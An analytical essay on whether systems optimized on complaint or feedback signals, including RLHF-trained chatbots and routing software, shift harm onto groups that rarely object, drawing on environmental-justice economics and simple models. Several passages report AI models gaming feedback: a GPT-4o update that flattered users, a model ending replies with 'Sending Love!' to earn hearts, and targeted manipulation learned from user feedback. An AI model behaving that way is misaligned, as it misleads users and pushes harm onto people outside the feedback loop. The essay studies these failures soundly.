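# Do Systems Trained on Complaints Shift Harm onto People Who Cannot Object?

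## Training on complaints, and the question it raises

Suppose a city wants to reduce truck noise at night. It already runs a complaint line, so it buys routing software whose only goal is to find the routes that bring in the fewest calls. In most of the city, about one in ten households woken by a truck will call. In one district, where many tenants rent by the month and speak little of the operators' language, about one in two hundred will. A route that wakes a thousand households therefore brings in about five calls in that district, compared with about a hundred in most of the city.

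The software might reduce complaints by routing trucks along roads with fewer bedrooms, which would benefit everyone. It might also reduce them by sending the trucks through the district whose residents rarely phone. Calls would then fall by 95 percent even if just as many people lay awake, and by 90 percent if the streets there were so narrow that each truck woke twice as many. This could happen without anyone at city hall intending it, and the software would need only a count of calls for each route, with no information about who lives where.

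The question is whether systems like this one push harm onto people who cannot object and have nobody to object for them. The answer isn't obvious, because officials and companies also learn about harm through complaints, and a fix that one caller wins can benefit neighbors who never called. Scholars of American environmental policy have argued for decades over a version of this question, which is whether hazardous-waste facilities went to the communities least able to resist them.

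A complaint signal is any measure that an organization builds from people's objections or ratings and then trains or manages a system to improve. An optimizer is any process that searches for the best score on a measure, such as a trained model, or a firm or agency whose managers watch the number. The reporting rate is the chance that a given harm to a member of a group produces a complaint that enters the signal. In the imaginary city, it is one in ten across most of the city and one in two hundred in the district that rarely phones.

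### How objections become a training target

The most familiar complaint signal is a button. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It lists five things a user might do after a reply: give it a thumbs-up, give it a thumbs-down, add a heart, write a comment, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Developers can train a small model to predict each of these actions, then favor replies that it predicts users will respond to well.

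Social networks do something similar with reports. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that ranks posts on X estimates the probability that a viewer will take each of fifteen actions, including reporting the post and muting or blocking its author. It then combines these probabilities into one score, with positive weights for welcome actions and negative weights for unwelcome ones. Social Media Today gives the weight of a report as −234 and that of a like as 0.5. These weights multiply probabilities rather than counts of actual reports and likes, so a post with an even chance of a like gains 0.25 points, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report removes nearly all of that gain. The penalty lowers the post only in the feeds of viewers who seem likely to report it.

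Appeals and human interventions also work as signals. A benefits office can judge its caseworkers, or its software, by how many decisions people contest. A company testing driverless cars can count how often the safety driver takes the wheel. These signals differ greatly in what they require of the person who objects. A thumbs-down takes one tap, while an appeal may take documents, meeting a deadline, and some knowledge of the rules. An intervention requires someone who is present, watching, and able to stop the machine.

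Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard three-step method for training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It usually uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one.

Developers start by collecting ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations and asked which they preferred. Contractors could also rate the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them, and the researchers left out the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, using 40 contractors who ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts.

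The next step is to fit a reward model, which is a model that predicts the ratings. It gives every output a score r, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the choices people make:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two options with equal scores are predicted to be chosen equally often, while an option that leads by one point is predicted to be chosen about 73 percent of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Researchers use a reward model because reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of trial and error, and having people judge all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgments on less than 1 percent of what their system did and used the reward model for the rest.

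The developers then use the reward model to train the main model. The main model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People look at almost none of these answers. If a kind of harm never affected the raters' choices, the scores don't reflect it, however long the training runs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

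Some developers have therefore turned to users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary people, which seems fair. But while developers choose and instruct paid raters and get an answer on every item, users respond only when they feel like it. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", in Meta's assistant, which only about 0.1 percent of messages received. They labeled those messages 1 and the others 0, so a pleased user who didn't bother to tap left the same label as one who was bored or hurt by the reply. To give the model enough positive cases to learn from, they raised the share of hearts to 10 percent in a training set of a million examples. They also noticed that the model gave low scores to some proper refusals,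 since people seldom send a heart to an assistant that has just refused them.

Companies tend to mix the two sources. Han and colleagues weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgments, and added the heart score at 0.1 or 0.3. Nie and colleagues kept trained annotators as the main source of reward because they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) still defends the signal as often useful, on the ground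 that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the GPT-3 project with Ouyang, called using thumbs-up data at all "risky" in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

By contrast, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender, treats raw user feedback as the safer training target, because a reward model only estimates what users like and a system can learn to exploit its errors. In a live test, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for training on the reward model. The reasoning is sound for users, but it does not extend to other people whom a system affects.

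The general form of the worry about exploited errors is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Once people make a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers it alongside reward hacking, which is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. When nobody is optimizing the number of calls, it tracks truck noise fairly well, because noise is the main reason people call. An optimizer, however, searches thousands of possible routes for the lowest count. A count can be low because there is little noise or because the noise produces few calls, and the search does not distinguish between these cases. The more routes it covers, the more likely it is to find one where the noise simply produces few calls. Han and colleagues saw a harmless instance when they optimized a model too strongly for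 hearts from users. People often send a heart as a conversation winds up, and the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!".

### Leaving, speaking up and getting organized

Social scientists were studying who complains long before anyone trained a chatbot. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts from the observation that people unhappy with a firm, a club or a state have two basic options. They can leave (exit), or they can say what is wrong and press for change (voice). In the truck example, moving house is exit and phoning the city is voice.

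A complaint signal records voice, meaning people speaking up. Unless somebody also tracks exit, meaning people leaving, departures distort the count. When a family moves away and stops phoning, the number of complaints falls, which looks like an improvement. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, adds that some people can neither leave nor speak, and calls that situation a sign of oppression. People who can complain may still have reasons not to. Organizations sometimes punish those who point out their faults. Even without punishment, the time and trouble of complaining often outweigh whatever one person could hope to gain, and a single complaint may achieve nothing until others join in.

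In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act together to advance it. Suppose a new truck route saves two freight companies $200,000 a year each and costs 100,000 residents $10 each in lost sleep. The residents' total loss of $1 million is more than twice the companies' gain of $400,000. Yet each company has good reason to pay a lawyer to attend the hearing, while no resident would give up an evening for $10. Each resident also knows that one more person at the hearing will hardly change the result, and that if the neighbors win, the street will be quiet even for those who stayed home. If all the residents reason this way, none of them will attend.

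Olson concluded that large groups do not organize voluntarily unless something compels their members or rewards them individually for taking part. Small groups may, since each member's share of the gain can be big enough to justify the effort, though even they usually do less than would be best for them. Olson ended the book with the groups that have no lobby, "those who suffer in silence". Consumers and taxpayers are among them because there are so many of them. Migrant farm laborers, whose needs Olson thought urgent, are also included.

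The theory concerns shared benefits, so it applies to some complaints much better than to others. A customer who disputes a wrong bill keeps the whole refund and has good reason to write in, whereas a resident who gets a truck route changed shares the benefit with the entire street. Olson also allowed that people disregard burdens below a certain threshold, which is why many will vote or sign a petition for a cause they would never give money to. Tapping a thumbs-down button may well fall below that threshold, but filing a formal appeal does not.

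Not everyone accepts that being large handicaps a group. Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of group size*, points out that women and Black Americans have built far larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have. A large group has more resources and more members who might contribute them. A protest needs some minimum number of committed people, and a big university is more likely to have that many than a small one. On this view, a large public whose members are each only slightly affected can still be heard if a few of them care enough to speak for the rest, and the groups likely to go unheard are those with no such members.

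### People without advocates

Silence alone does not put a person at risk. Infants never phone a hotline, but their parents do. An advocate is a person or body that objects on behalf of someone else who is harmed, and it can be a relative, a union, a charity, a journalist or a public inspector. The question concerns people who rarely object and have no advocate either. They are a mixed collection, and one person can belong under several of these headings at once:

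- People who do not know that they have been harmed. A job applicant whom screening software wrongly rejected sees only a form letter. A family may drink contaminated well water for years if the contaminant has no taste.
- People who know, but cannot reach the channel. They may have no phone or no account, or the form may exist only in a language they don't read. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that AI systems often shut out speakers of less dominant languages, and people who get little use from a product have little occasion to rate it.
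- People who could complain and are afraid to, such as a tenant without a lease, a prisoner, or a farm worker whose visa depends on the employer.
- People who are not users. The thumbs-down button in a chatbot belongs to the person typing. It does not belong to the former partner about whom that person is writing, or to the employee whose dismissal the chatbot is helping to draft. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that an action can help one party and harm another, and in this arrangement only the party getting the help does the rating.
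- People who do not exist yet, such as the future residents of land that a factory is polluting now. No channel, however simple or safe, can raise their reporting rate above zero, so any objection on their behalf has to come from an advocate.

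## Shifting harm, neglecting it and hiding it

The routing software in the imaginary city reduced calls by rerouting trucks. The city could reduce calls by a similar amount without changing any routes if it closed the phone line at ten in the evening. People on the noisy streets would sleep just as badly, and nobody could tell from the number of calls alone whether the city had rerouted the trucks or closed the line.

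The number of complaints from a group is roughly the harm it suffers multiplied by its reporting rate, so an optimizer can reduce total complaints by changing either one. It can move harm to people who rarely report it, or relieve harm only for people who report it. It can also leave the harm in place and lower the reporting rate by concealing the harm, silencing people or buying them off.

| | What happens | Test | Example |
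|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | One group's harm falls because another group's rises | Did one group's relief cause another group's harm? | The city moves night trucks from streets that phone to streets that don't |
| Neglect | A group's harm stays in place because it brings few complaints | Do officials fix the same harm where people complain about it? | The city repairs rattling manhole covers only on streets that phone |
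| Concealment | The harm becomes harder to notice | Would people complain if they knew? | A factory burns its dirtiest waste after dark, when nobody can see the smoke |
| Silencing | Complaining becomes harder | Do people who notice the same harm now report it less often because of the extra trouble? | An English-only web form replaces the phone line |
| Buying off | Someone pays the complainers to stop | Did the money end the complaints while the harm went on? | A developer pays the one neighbor who has hired a lawyer, and the whole street still hears the noise |

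Hiding harm can also lead to shifting it. An English-only complaint form reduces reporting most among people who don't read English. Routing software that uses the new data is then more likely to send trucks down their streets, because trucks there lead to fewer recorded complaints.

### Telling shifting from neglect

Under both shifting and neglect, people who phone end up with quieter nights than people who don't, so a map showing that pattern fits either one. Getting the district that rarely complains to report more wouldn't distinguish them, because more calls from there would bring relief in both cases. An experiment could tell them apart by changing how often everyone else complains.

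The cross-effect is the change in one group's harm when another group's reporting rate rises and its own stays the same. In symbols, it is ΔH_B / Δr_A, where H_B is the harm to group B and r_A is the reporting rate of group A. Suppose twenty trucks a night pass through the district whose residents rarely phone, and the city launches an app that doubles the reporting rate everywhere else. If the software responds by sending thirty trucks through the district, the cross-effect is positive and the system is shifting harm. If the number stays at twenty, the cross-effect is zero and the district's problem is neglect. The number could also fall, say because the extra calls persuade the city to ban night deliveries, in which case the cross-effect is negative and the callers have helped the district too.

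The experiment can detect shifting only while the software can still send more trucks through the district. If it already sends every truck it can, more calls from elsewhere won't add any, and a system that has shifted all the harm it could will give the same zero result as one that shifts none.

Inspections are a borderline case. Suppose the city has six noise inspectors and sends all of them out of the quiet district to answer the new calls. Drivers in the quiet district notice and start leaving their engines running, so its nights get worse because other people complained more. This is shifting because the cross-effect is positive, although the city moved protection out of the district rather than trucks into it.

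### What "learns to" can mean

The claim that a system learns to put harm on quiet people can mean that the pattern emerged through training. The routing software starts with no bias toward any district, tries different routes, and gradually sends more trucks through the quiet district because this reduces calls. To show this, a researcher could train two copies that differ only in their complaint data, one on the real calls and the other on simulated calls that come from every district at the same rate. If only the copy trained on real calls concentrates trucks in the quiet district, and does so more strongly as training continues, the complaint signal is responsible.

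The system may instead have learned the pattern from past human decisions. If planners sent trucks through that district for thirty years, and developers trained the software to imitate their routes, it would do the same before processing any complaints. The pattern would appear in the old records and wouldn't grow when training on complaints began. The two explanations are hard to separate for chatbots, because RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on a huge amount of human writing. A study would at least have to compare the model before and after RLHF.

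The designers may also have chosen to shift the harm, and the best evidence of that is a document. Energy Justice Network's *Cerrell Associates’ Environmental Discrimination* reproduces a well-known one, which the consulting firm Cerrell Associates wrote for the California Waste Management Board in 1984, when residents were opposing plants that burn garbage for energy. Cerrell sent questionnaires to the officials and private planners behind the proposed plants and reviewed earlier research on who fights such projects. It concluded that people of every class resent having a big facility nearby, but that the better-off "possess better resources to effectuate their opposition". It therefore advised planners to keep middle- and upper-class neighborhoods out of the area within five miles of a site.

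The document is good evidence of what the consultants recommended, but much weaker evidence of what anybody built. Energy Justice Network, a campaign group, says that three of the 43 plants planned in California were built, all in communities of color. Three plants are too few to show that anyone followed the advice. Cerrell also warned that shipping garbage to distant rural towns hadn't worked, because people there fought back.

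A system can find or inherit the pattern without anyone wanting the result. Banzhaf (2011) makes this point about government agencies in *The Political Economy of Environmental Justice*. An agency may react to complaints simply because that is easier than looking for problems itself. It will then tend to serve organized and well-connected citizens best, even if no official wishes anyone else ill. Deliberate discrimination by an American government agency would violate the Constitution, so intent matters in court, but it doesn't affect whether the harm moved.

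### Hard cases

If the software sends the trucks along a road through empty fields, calls fall because nobody is there to wake. None of the five labels applies, and this is the best result a complaint optimizer can produce. Cerrell's advice put remoteness first, ahead of any profile of the neighbors, so the same document recommended both a harmless way to avoid opposition and a harmful one. A planner still has to check that the place is empty, because a map of registered households may miss the farm workers who sleep there in season.

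People may also move there later, which matters much more for buried waste than for truck noise. Boyce (2022), in *Political Economy of the Environment*, lists the absence of future generations as one reason people can impose environmental harm on others. If protests by today's neighbors lead a company to bury waste it would otherwise have treated, harm shifts from those neighbors to later residents. The cross-effect still makes sense here because it depends on the reporting rate of people alive now, but a researcher would have to forecast the harm instead of measuring it.

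Harm can also be spread so thinly that nobody complains. A plant whose smoke gives each of 1,000 neighbors a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal cancer would cause about one death. Suppose a taller chimney spreads the smoke over 100,000 people and cuts each person's risk to one in 100,000. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the plant would still cause about one death, but complaints would probably drop to almost nothing. This counts as shifting under the definition, since 99,000 people took on a risk so that 1,000 could shed most of theirs, though many people would think the new arrangement fairer. Spreading out noise, however, can reduce the total harm. A household that hears 300 trucks will not sleep through them, but if each truck passed a different household, all 300 households might sleep.

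Paying people not to complain is harder to judge. In 2010 the wind developer Caithness Energy offered residents near Ione, Oregon, $5,000 each to sign a waiver promising not to complain about turbine noise (Yardley, *Turbines too loud?*, 2010). One farmer asked whether to call it hush money. The Acoustic Ecology Institute's *Oregon wind farm neighbors refuse noise waiver payments, seek buyouts* explains that the waivers would let the company build closer to homes than the state's 36-decibel limit allowed. Some neighbors refused the offer, but the article defends such agreements as a valid way to deal with noise.

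That seems right for a neighbor who knows how loud the turbines will be, is free to refuse, and decides that the money is worth it. The neighbor's silence afterward is not a sign of injustice, although it makes complaints an unreliable measure of noise. But the person who hears the noise also has to be part of the trade. In Texas, one person can own a house and another the gas beneath it, so the gas owner signs the drilling lease and collects the royalties while the household lives with the drilling. Vissing (2016), in *Essays on the Economics of the Natural Gas Leasing Market*, compared the names on leases with those in sales records for a sample of leased homes near wells in one Texas county. About one in twelve seemed to be in that position.

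### The Coasian objection

An economist could defend the routing software. Trucks have to go somewhere, and people differ in how much they mind them. Some residents sleep heavily or work nights, and others would accept noise for a lower rent. Suppose each household on one street would pay $50 a month to keep the trucks away, and each household on another street of equal size would pay $5. Moving the trucks to the second street then produces a net gain of $45 per household, so the first street could compensate the second and still be better off. On this view, people who rarely complain are suffering little or care more about other things, and moving the burden to them is efficient.

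The argument draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1960 that people can trade the right to pollute if the law is clear about who holds it and bargaining costs little. Banzhaf explains that if residents have a right to clean air, a factory must pay them to accept smoke, so it will look for a place where people ask for the least. If the factory has a right to pollute, residents can pay it to stop. Either way, the smoke ends up near the people least willing to give up other things to avoid it.

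The reasoning can also apply where nobody bargains. Protest takes time and money, so people may protest more the more they mind. If so, complaints work like bids, and minimizing them with software works like a rough auction. Preventing the result could even hurt poor tenants, because a cleanup may raise their rent by more than the cleaner surroundings are worth to them.

Bargains like these do happen. Banzhaf cites a survey of the largest American household-waste landfills, which found that about half the owners compensated the surrounding communities, with payments averaging about $1.5 million in 1996. *Environmental applications of the Coase theorem*, a review of real cases, finds it unclear whether the bargains reached the best possible outcome or only improved on what came before. It still recommends them as a practical answer to problems that are hard to solve any other way.

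The objection is partly correct. Some streets produce few complaints because the noise doesn't hurt the people who live there, and the city should send its trucks to those streets. But on other streets people lie awake and mind the noise as much as anyone, yet don't phone. Complaints work as bids only if two people who mind the noise equally are equally likely to complain. In the imaginary city, insecure tenancies and language make some people less likely to complain, however much they mind losing sleep.

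Banzhaf accepts that a community's opposition may not match its wish to avoid pollution, because some communities have better access to officials or can organize more easily. Cerrell's advice depended on that mismatch. EnvJustice (2015) also rules out Coasian bargaining when the harm lies in the future, or when many people are involved and bargaining is costly, partly because members of a large group tend to leave the effort to others, as Olson argued.

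People who live beside a hazard may still mind it. *Recent Findings and Methodologies in Economics Research in Environmental Justice* (Cain, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on rental housing in the United States in which landlords of homes in less polluted places were less likely to answer inquiries from people with African American or Hispanic names than from people with white names. A family may also choose a home without knowing about pollution it can't see.

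A family with little money may offer only $5 for quiet that it needs as badly as a household offering $50. Boyce objects that measuring value by what people will pay gives equal weight to every dollar instead of every person. Under this method, a change also counts as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do. Banzhaf agrees that the outcome is efficient only given the existing distribution of income, but thinks that redistributing income would probably help the poor more than improving their environment. They would still disagree about the source of the unfairness even if everyone complained at the same rate.

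### A test with gas leases

Shale-gas drilling in Tarrant County, Texas, which includes Fort Worth, let economists test the Coasian view under conditions that should favor it. Gas owners had clear legal rights, courts enforced their contracts, and companies needed a signed lease to extract the gas. Besides royalties, an owner could bargain for clauses that limited noise or made the company repair damage to the land. Timmins and Vissing (2015), in *Valuing Leases for Shale Gas Development*, note that most states leave the leasing stage largely unregulated, so these clauses partly substitute for regulation.

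The test compares the terms that different households got. A household's income, education or family makeup might affect how much it would give up to avoid drilling nuisance. After accounting for those, it is hard to see why race or language should affect how much nuisance a household accepts, unless something other than costs and benefits is shaping the deal. Timmins and Vissing (2022), in *Environmental Justice and Coasian Bargaining*, found that wealth affected the outcome, as the Coasian view predicts. But race, ethnicity and language still played important roles after they controlled for income, house size and land. Wichman and Cunningham (2017), summarizing this line of research, report that poor English was associated with fewer protective clauses.

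Vissing's dissertation contains an earlier version of the study, with nearly 8,000 leases signed by people who owned both the house and the gas. The comparison controlled for income, land, drilling company, year and well site. Hispanic owners were about 5 percentage points less likely than white owners to have a clause limiting noise. Roughly a fifth of leases had an environmental clause, and Hispanic owners were about 4 points less likely to have one. Black owners were 2.6 points less likely than white owners to have an environmental clause, and their gap in noise clauses was too small to distinguish from chance. But Hispanic owners were about 3 points more likely to have a clause on damage to the land. On an index of overall lease quality, Hispanic owners scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower, a modest difference.

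Vissing found no sign that these owners gave up protections in return for more money, as a defender of the Coasian view might suspect they did. Royalty rates did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity. In a small sample of 632 signing bonuses, Hispanic owners received less, but the estimate becomes too imprecise to interpret once language is included. *Negotiations of Oil and Gas Auxiliary Lease Clauses*, a study of leases in Pennsylvania, found that companies raised pay and granted protective clauses together, which suggests that some owners are in a position to get better leases overall.

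Timmins and Vissing found that failing to negotiate protections into a lease raised the risk of later drilling violations, and that local ordinances did not make up for the missing protections.

These results count against the assumption that people who get worse terms must mind the harm less. They don't settle the matter, because in the earlier version Vissing had data on education, household size and age only by neighborhood, so families may have differed in ways the data missed. The results apply to complaint signals only by analogy, since the companies were negotiating contracts, not trying to minimize complaints. The comparison showed that some owners got weaker leases than others, but it didn't measure a cross-effect, so it doesn't show that their weak leases made stronger ones possible for anyone else.

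## The argument that minimizing complaints moves harm to the quiet

The theoretical case for expecting a complaint signal to move harm from one group to another has five premises:

1. The optimizer can move harm between groups.
2. The groups report harm at different rates.
3. The optimizer can detect the difference, or stumble on it by trial.
4. It searches hard enough to exploit the difference.
5. Nothing else in its objective stops it.

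If all five premises are true, the arrangement with the fewest complaints puts more harm on the group that reports less. A two-district model shows how much more, and what happens when one premise is false.

### Two districts and twelve trucks

Suppose districts A and B are the same size and share a burden of 12 trucks a night. The reporting rate is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. Let a and b be the average number of trucks a night in A and B, so that a + b = 12.

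In the simplest version, every truck does one unit of harm, and the city receives 0.5a + 0.1b complaints when there are a trucks in A and b trucks in B. Moving a truck from A to B always removes 0.4 complaints, so the software moves every truck to B. Complaints fall from 3.6 under an even split to 1.2. Total harm stays at 12, but B now bears all of it. The software would also move every truck if the reporting rates were 0.50 in A and 0.49 in B.

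But harm often grows faster than the burden. One truck may wake a few light sleepers, while a dozen can keep a whole street awake. If the harm in each district is the square of its burden, total harm is a² + b² and complaints are 0.5a² + 0.1b². Each truck sent to B now adds more complaints than the one before. The software stops moving trucks to B when moving one more would add as many complaints there as it would prevent in A, which happens when 2 × 0.5a = 2 × 0.1b, or b = 5a. That gives two trucks in A and ten in B.

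| | Trucks in A | Trucks in B | Complaints | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 6 | 6 | 21.6 | 72 |
| Fewest complaints | 2 | 10 | 12 | 104 |

Complaints fall by 44 percent even though true harm rises by the same percentage, so an official who sees only the calls would think the software had worked very well.

In general, B's burden is b = 12 × r_A / (r_A + r_B), where r_A and r_B are the reporting rates. If an app raises A's rate from 0.5 to 0.9 while B's stays at 0.1, B's burden rises from 10 to 10.8 and its harm from 100 to about 117, although nobody in B has changed their behavior. This is shifting because the cross-effect is positive.

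*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity for AI training. Its "participation alignment externality" is the change in one person's welfare when developers add another person's data to the training set. If the city counted only B's complaints, it would send every truck to A. Adding A's complaints brings ten trucks to B and raises the harm there from 0 to 100. If the city counted only A's complaints, adding B's would raise the harm in A from 0 to 4.

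### Removing trucks instead of moving them

Suppose the city can't reroute trucks but can take them off the road, and each district starts with 12 of its own. Officials consider removing a truck as bad as two complaints, so they remove trucks only while each removal prevents more than two. This leaves two trucks in A and ten in B, as before. But raising A's reporting rate to 0.9 now reduces A to about 1.1 trucks and leaves B at ten, so the cross-effect is zero and this is neglect.

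The result depends on the city being able to buy as many removals as it wants at that price. If it has a fixed budget for 12 removals, it still ends up with two trucks in A and ten in B. But if A's rate then rises to 0.9, the city spends more of the budget in A, and B's burden rises to 10.8. As with the noise inspectors, this counts as shifting even though no truck has moved, and B is still better off than when it had 12 trucks. Agencies usually work within a fixed budget in any one year, so what looks like neglect may often be shifting of this kind.

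### Cutting harm may be cheaper

An optimizer will reduce harm instead of moving it if that gives a lower total of complaints and penalties, and the quiet district may then benefit too. Suppose the software can move the original 12 trucks freely or remove them for a penalty, again counted in complaints.

At a price of 1, the software removes half the trucks and leaves one in A and five in B. Both districts are better off than under an even split, although A gains much more. At 1.5, it removes three trucks and leaves 7.5 in B, which is worse than B's even share of six. At 2 or more, it removes none, and B gets ten.

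So the objection is right about many harms. A factory that can fit a cheap filter doesn't need to move somewhere people complain less. Some harms can't be shifted onto other people at all. For example, a chatbot that gives one user a rude answer hasn't spared anyone else. But other harms involve a trade-off. A chatbot that refuses to help write a threatening letter annoys the user but protects the recipient.

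The middle case exposes another weakness in the cross-effect as a test. At a price of 1.5, raising A's rate from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the software remove more trucks from A but leaves B at 7.5. The experiment would show no shifting, although A's complaints have already pushed B above its even share. It would detect the shift only if A started out almost as quiet as B.

### Bystanders may complain

In this model, where the trucks go depends on the ratio between the two complaint rates, so they would go to the same places if both districts complained a tenth as often. When harm grows with the square of the burden, a modest gap between the rates adds little harm. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, B gets about 6.7 trucks and total harm rises by 1 percent.

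Other people can close the gap by complaining on B's behalf. If residents report a tenth of the harm in B and outsiders report another four-tenths, B's rate equals A's and the software splits the trucks evenly. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes a formal channel for this in British policing. Since 2018, designated organizations have been able to file "super-complaints" about harmful patterns in police work, and these complaints get special treatment.

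Informal help is less dependable. *A Civics-oriented Approach to Understanding Intersectionally Marginalized Users' Experience with Hate Speech* (2024) describes a woman who was bullied online and sent her friends the bullies' account names so that her friends could report them too. One participant believed that Facebook deletes an account only after many reports, and said this discouraged minority women from reporting. If a platform does work that way, someone with few friends online has little chance of getting a bully's account deleted, and bullies can organize reports too.

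Bystanders also have to notice the harm and have some reason to act. In the truck example, the residents of A are best placed to speak for B because they know how to reach the city and get results, but their own streets have just become quieter.

### Finding the quiet district by trial

Starting from six trucks in each district, the software can test the effect of moving one truck. Moving it from A to B lowers expected complaints from 21.6 to 17.4, while moving it from B to A raises them to 27. If the software keeps making whichever move lowers the count, expected complaints fall to 14.4, then 12.6, then 12. Moving one more truck to B would raise them back to 12.6, so the software stops.

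Noise in real complaint counts makes the minimum harder to find. If calls arrive independently, a nightly count of about 20 will often vary by four or five through chance alone, so one quiet night after a change is almost no evidence that the change reduced complaints. Over 30 nights of each arrangement, the first move would reduce calls by about 126, nearly four times the typical chance variation. The final move reduces calls so little that the software would need about nine months of each arrangement to tell the reduction from chance. A small city's software might therefore quickly find which direction reduces complaints but never reach the minimum.

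A company with millions of users doesn't have to wait that long. Its model may also receive details that indicate how a particular person is likely to respond. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training language models on simulated user feedback could produce harmful, targeted behavior, which suggests that a model can learn differences between people from feedback alone.

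### How hard the system has to push

Few cities try to reduce complaints to the lowest possible number, and a moderate effort may do more good than harm. Suppose the city starts with ten trucks in A and two in B, with complaints at 50.4 and true harm at 104. Moving four trucks to B evens out the burden and reduces complaints to 21.6 and harm to 72. Moving four more reduces complaints to 12 but raises harm back to 104. Complaints fall with both moves, so the city cannot tell from the complaint count when to stop.

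Researchers describe the same pattern in AI training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correlate with real quality early in training, but this correlation later breaks down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a weak enough system pursuing an imperfect objective can improve on the present, but a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe unless people specify the objective in an astronomical amount of detail.

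*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, further optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. In the truck example, the effect of minimizing complaints therefore depends on whether routes differ more in how many people the trucks wake or in how readily those people phone to complain.

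The result also depends on the starting point. If the burden starts out even, the first move does harm, though it raises the total only from 72 to 74. In that case, a weak optimizer does a little damage and a strong one does a lot.

The same pressure can arise without software. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to set fair electricity prices but also cares about her reputation. The electric company knows its own costs and can publicize her mistakes, but it protests only when she sets prices too low. Less able regulators therefore tend to favor the company, which raises household bills. Leaver notes that consumers may struggle to organize a protest, as Olson's theory predicts.

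Leaver tested the idea on state utility commissions in the United States. Regulators with longer terms should worry less about their next job, so they should open more price reviews when a company's costs fall. Regulators with longer terms did open more reviews, and each extra year in the term was associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. The evidence is indirect, because term length is only a proxy for fear of criticism, but it suggests that even public-spirited officials may give in to whoever complains.

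Organizations can respond by paying less attention to complaints. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, showed that when officials tend to give in to avoid complaints, it can be efficient for an agency to ignore some legitimate ones. That may help with customers who demand things they shouldn't get, but it wouldn't help B when the city chooses where to send trucks. Ignoring half of all complaints reduces the rates from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.05, but their ratio stays the same and B still gets ten trucks.

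### What else the system is trying to do

Hardly any real system minimizes only complaints. Cities have noise laws, and AI developers add safety scores and rules about what a model must refuse. Any of these could stop the shift if it covers the people who would otherwise bear the harm.

Developers don't always consider people who cannot object when they design their measures. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve human well-being, observes that commercial training focuses on satisfying individual users and that developers mostly check effects on the population afterward. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) adds that the present user's preferences can't be the whole objective when a request affects other people.

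But the people giving the feedback may care about strangers. Suppose the residents of A mind the harm in B a fifth as much as their own, and complain accordingly. B's burden then falls from 10 trucks to about 8.6. For an even split, they would have to mind B's harm four-fifths as much as their own, which is a lot to expect of people across town. Paid raters might do better, since they gain nothing from a harmful answer and their employer can instruct them to consider other people.

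Concern for strangers helps only if people know about the harm, and many prefer not to know. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from experiments with 6,531 participants, who could easily find out how their choices affected others. Forty percent avoided finding out, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided the information.

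People who avoid information about how their choices affect others are often looking for an excuse to be selfish, but a paid rater doesn't need one. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* describes a situation closer to a rater's. Most participants looked at the information, but about 20 percent ignored it even when the decision affected only other people, compared with about 23 percent when their own money was at stake. Removing self-interest therefore made little difference.

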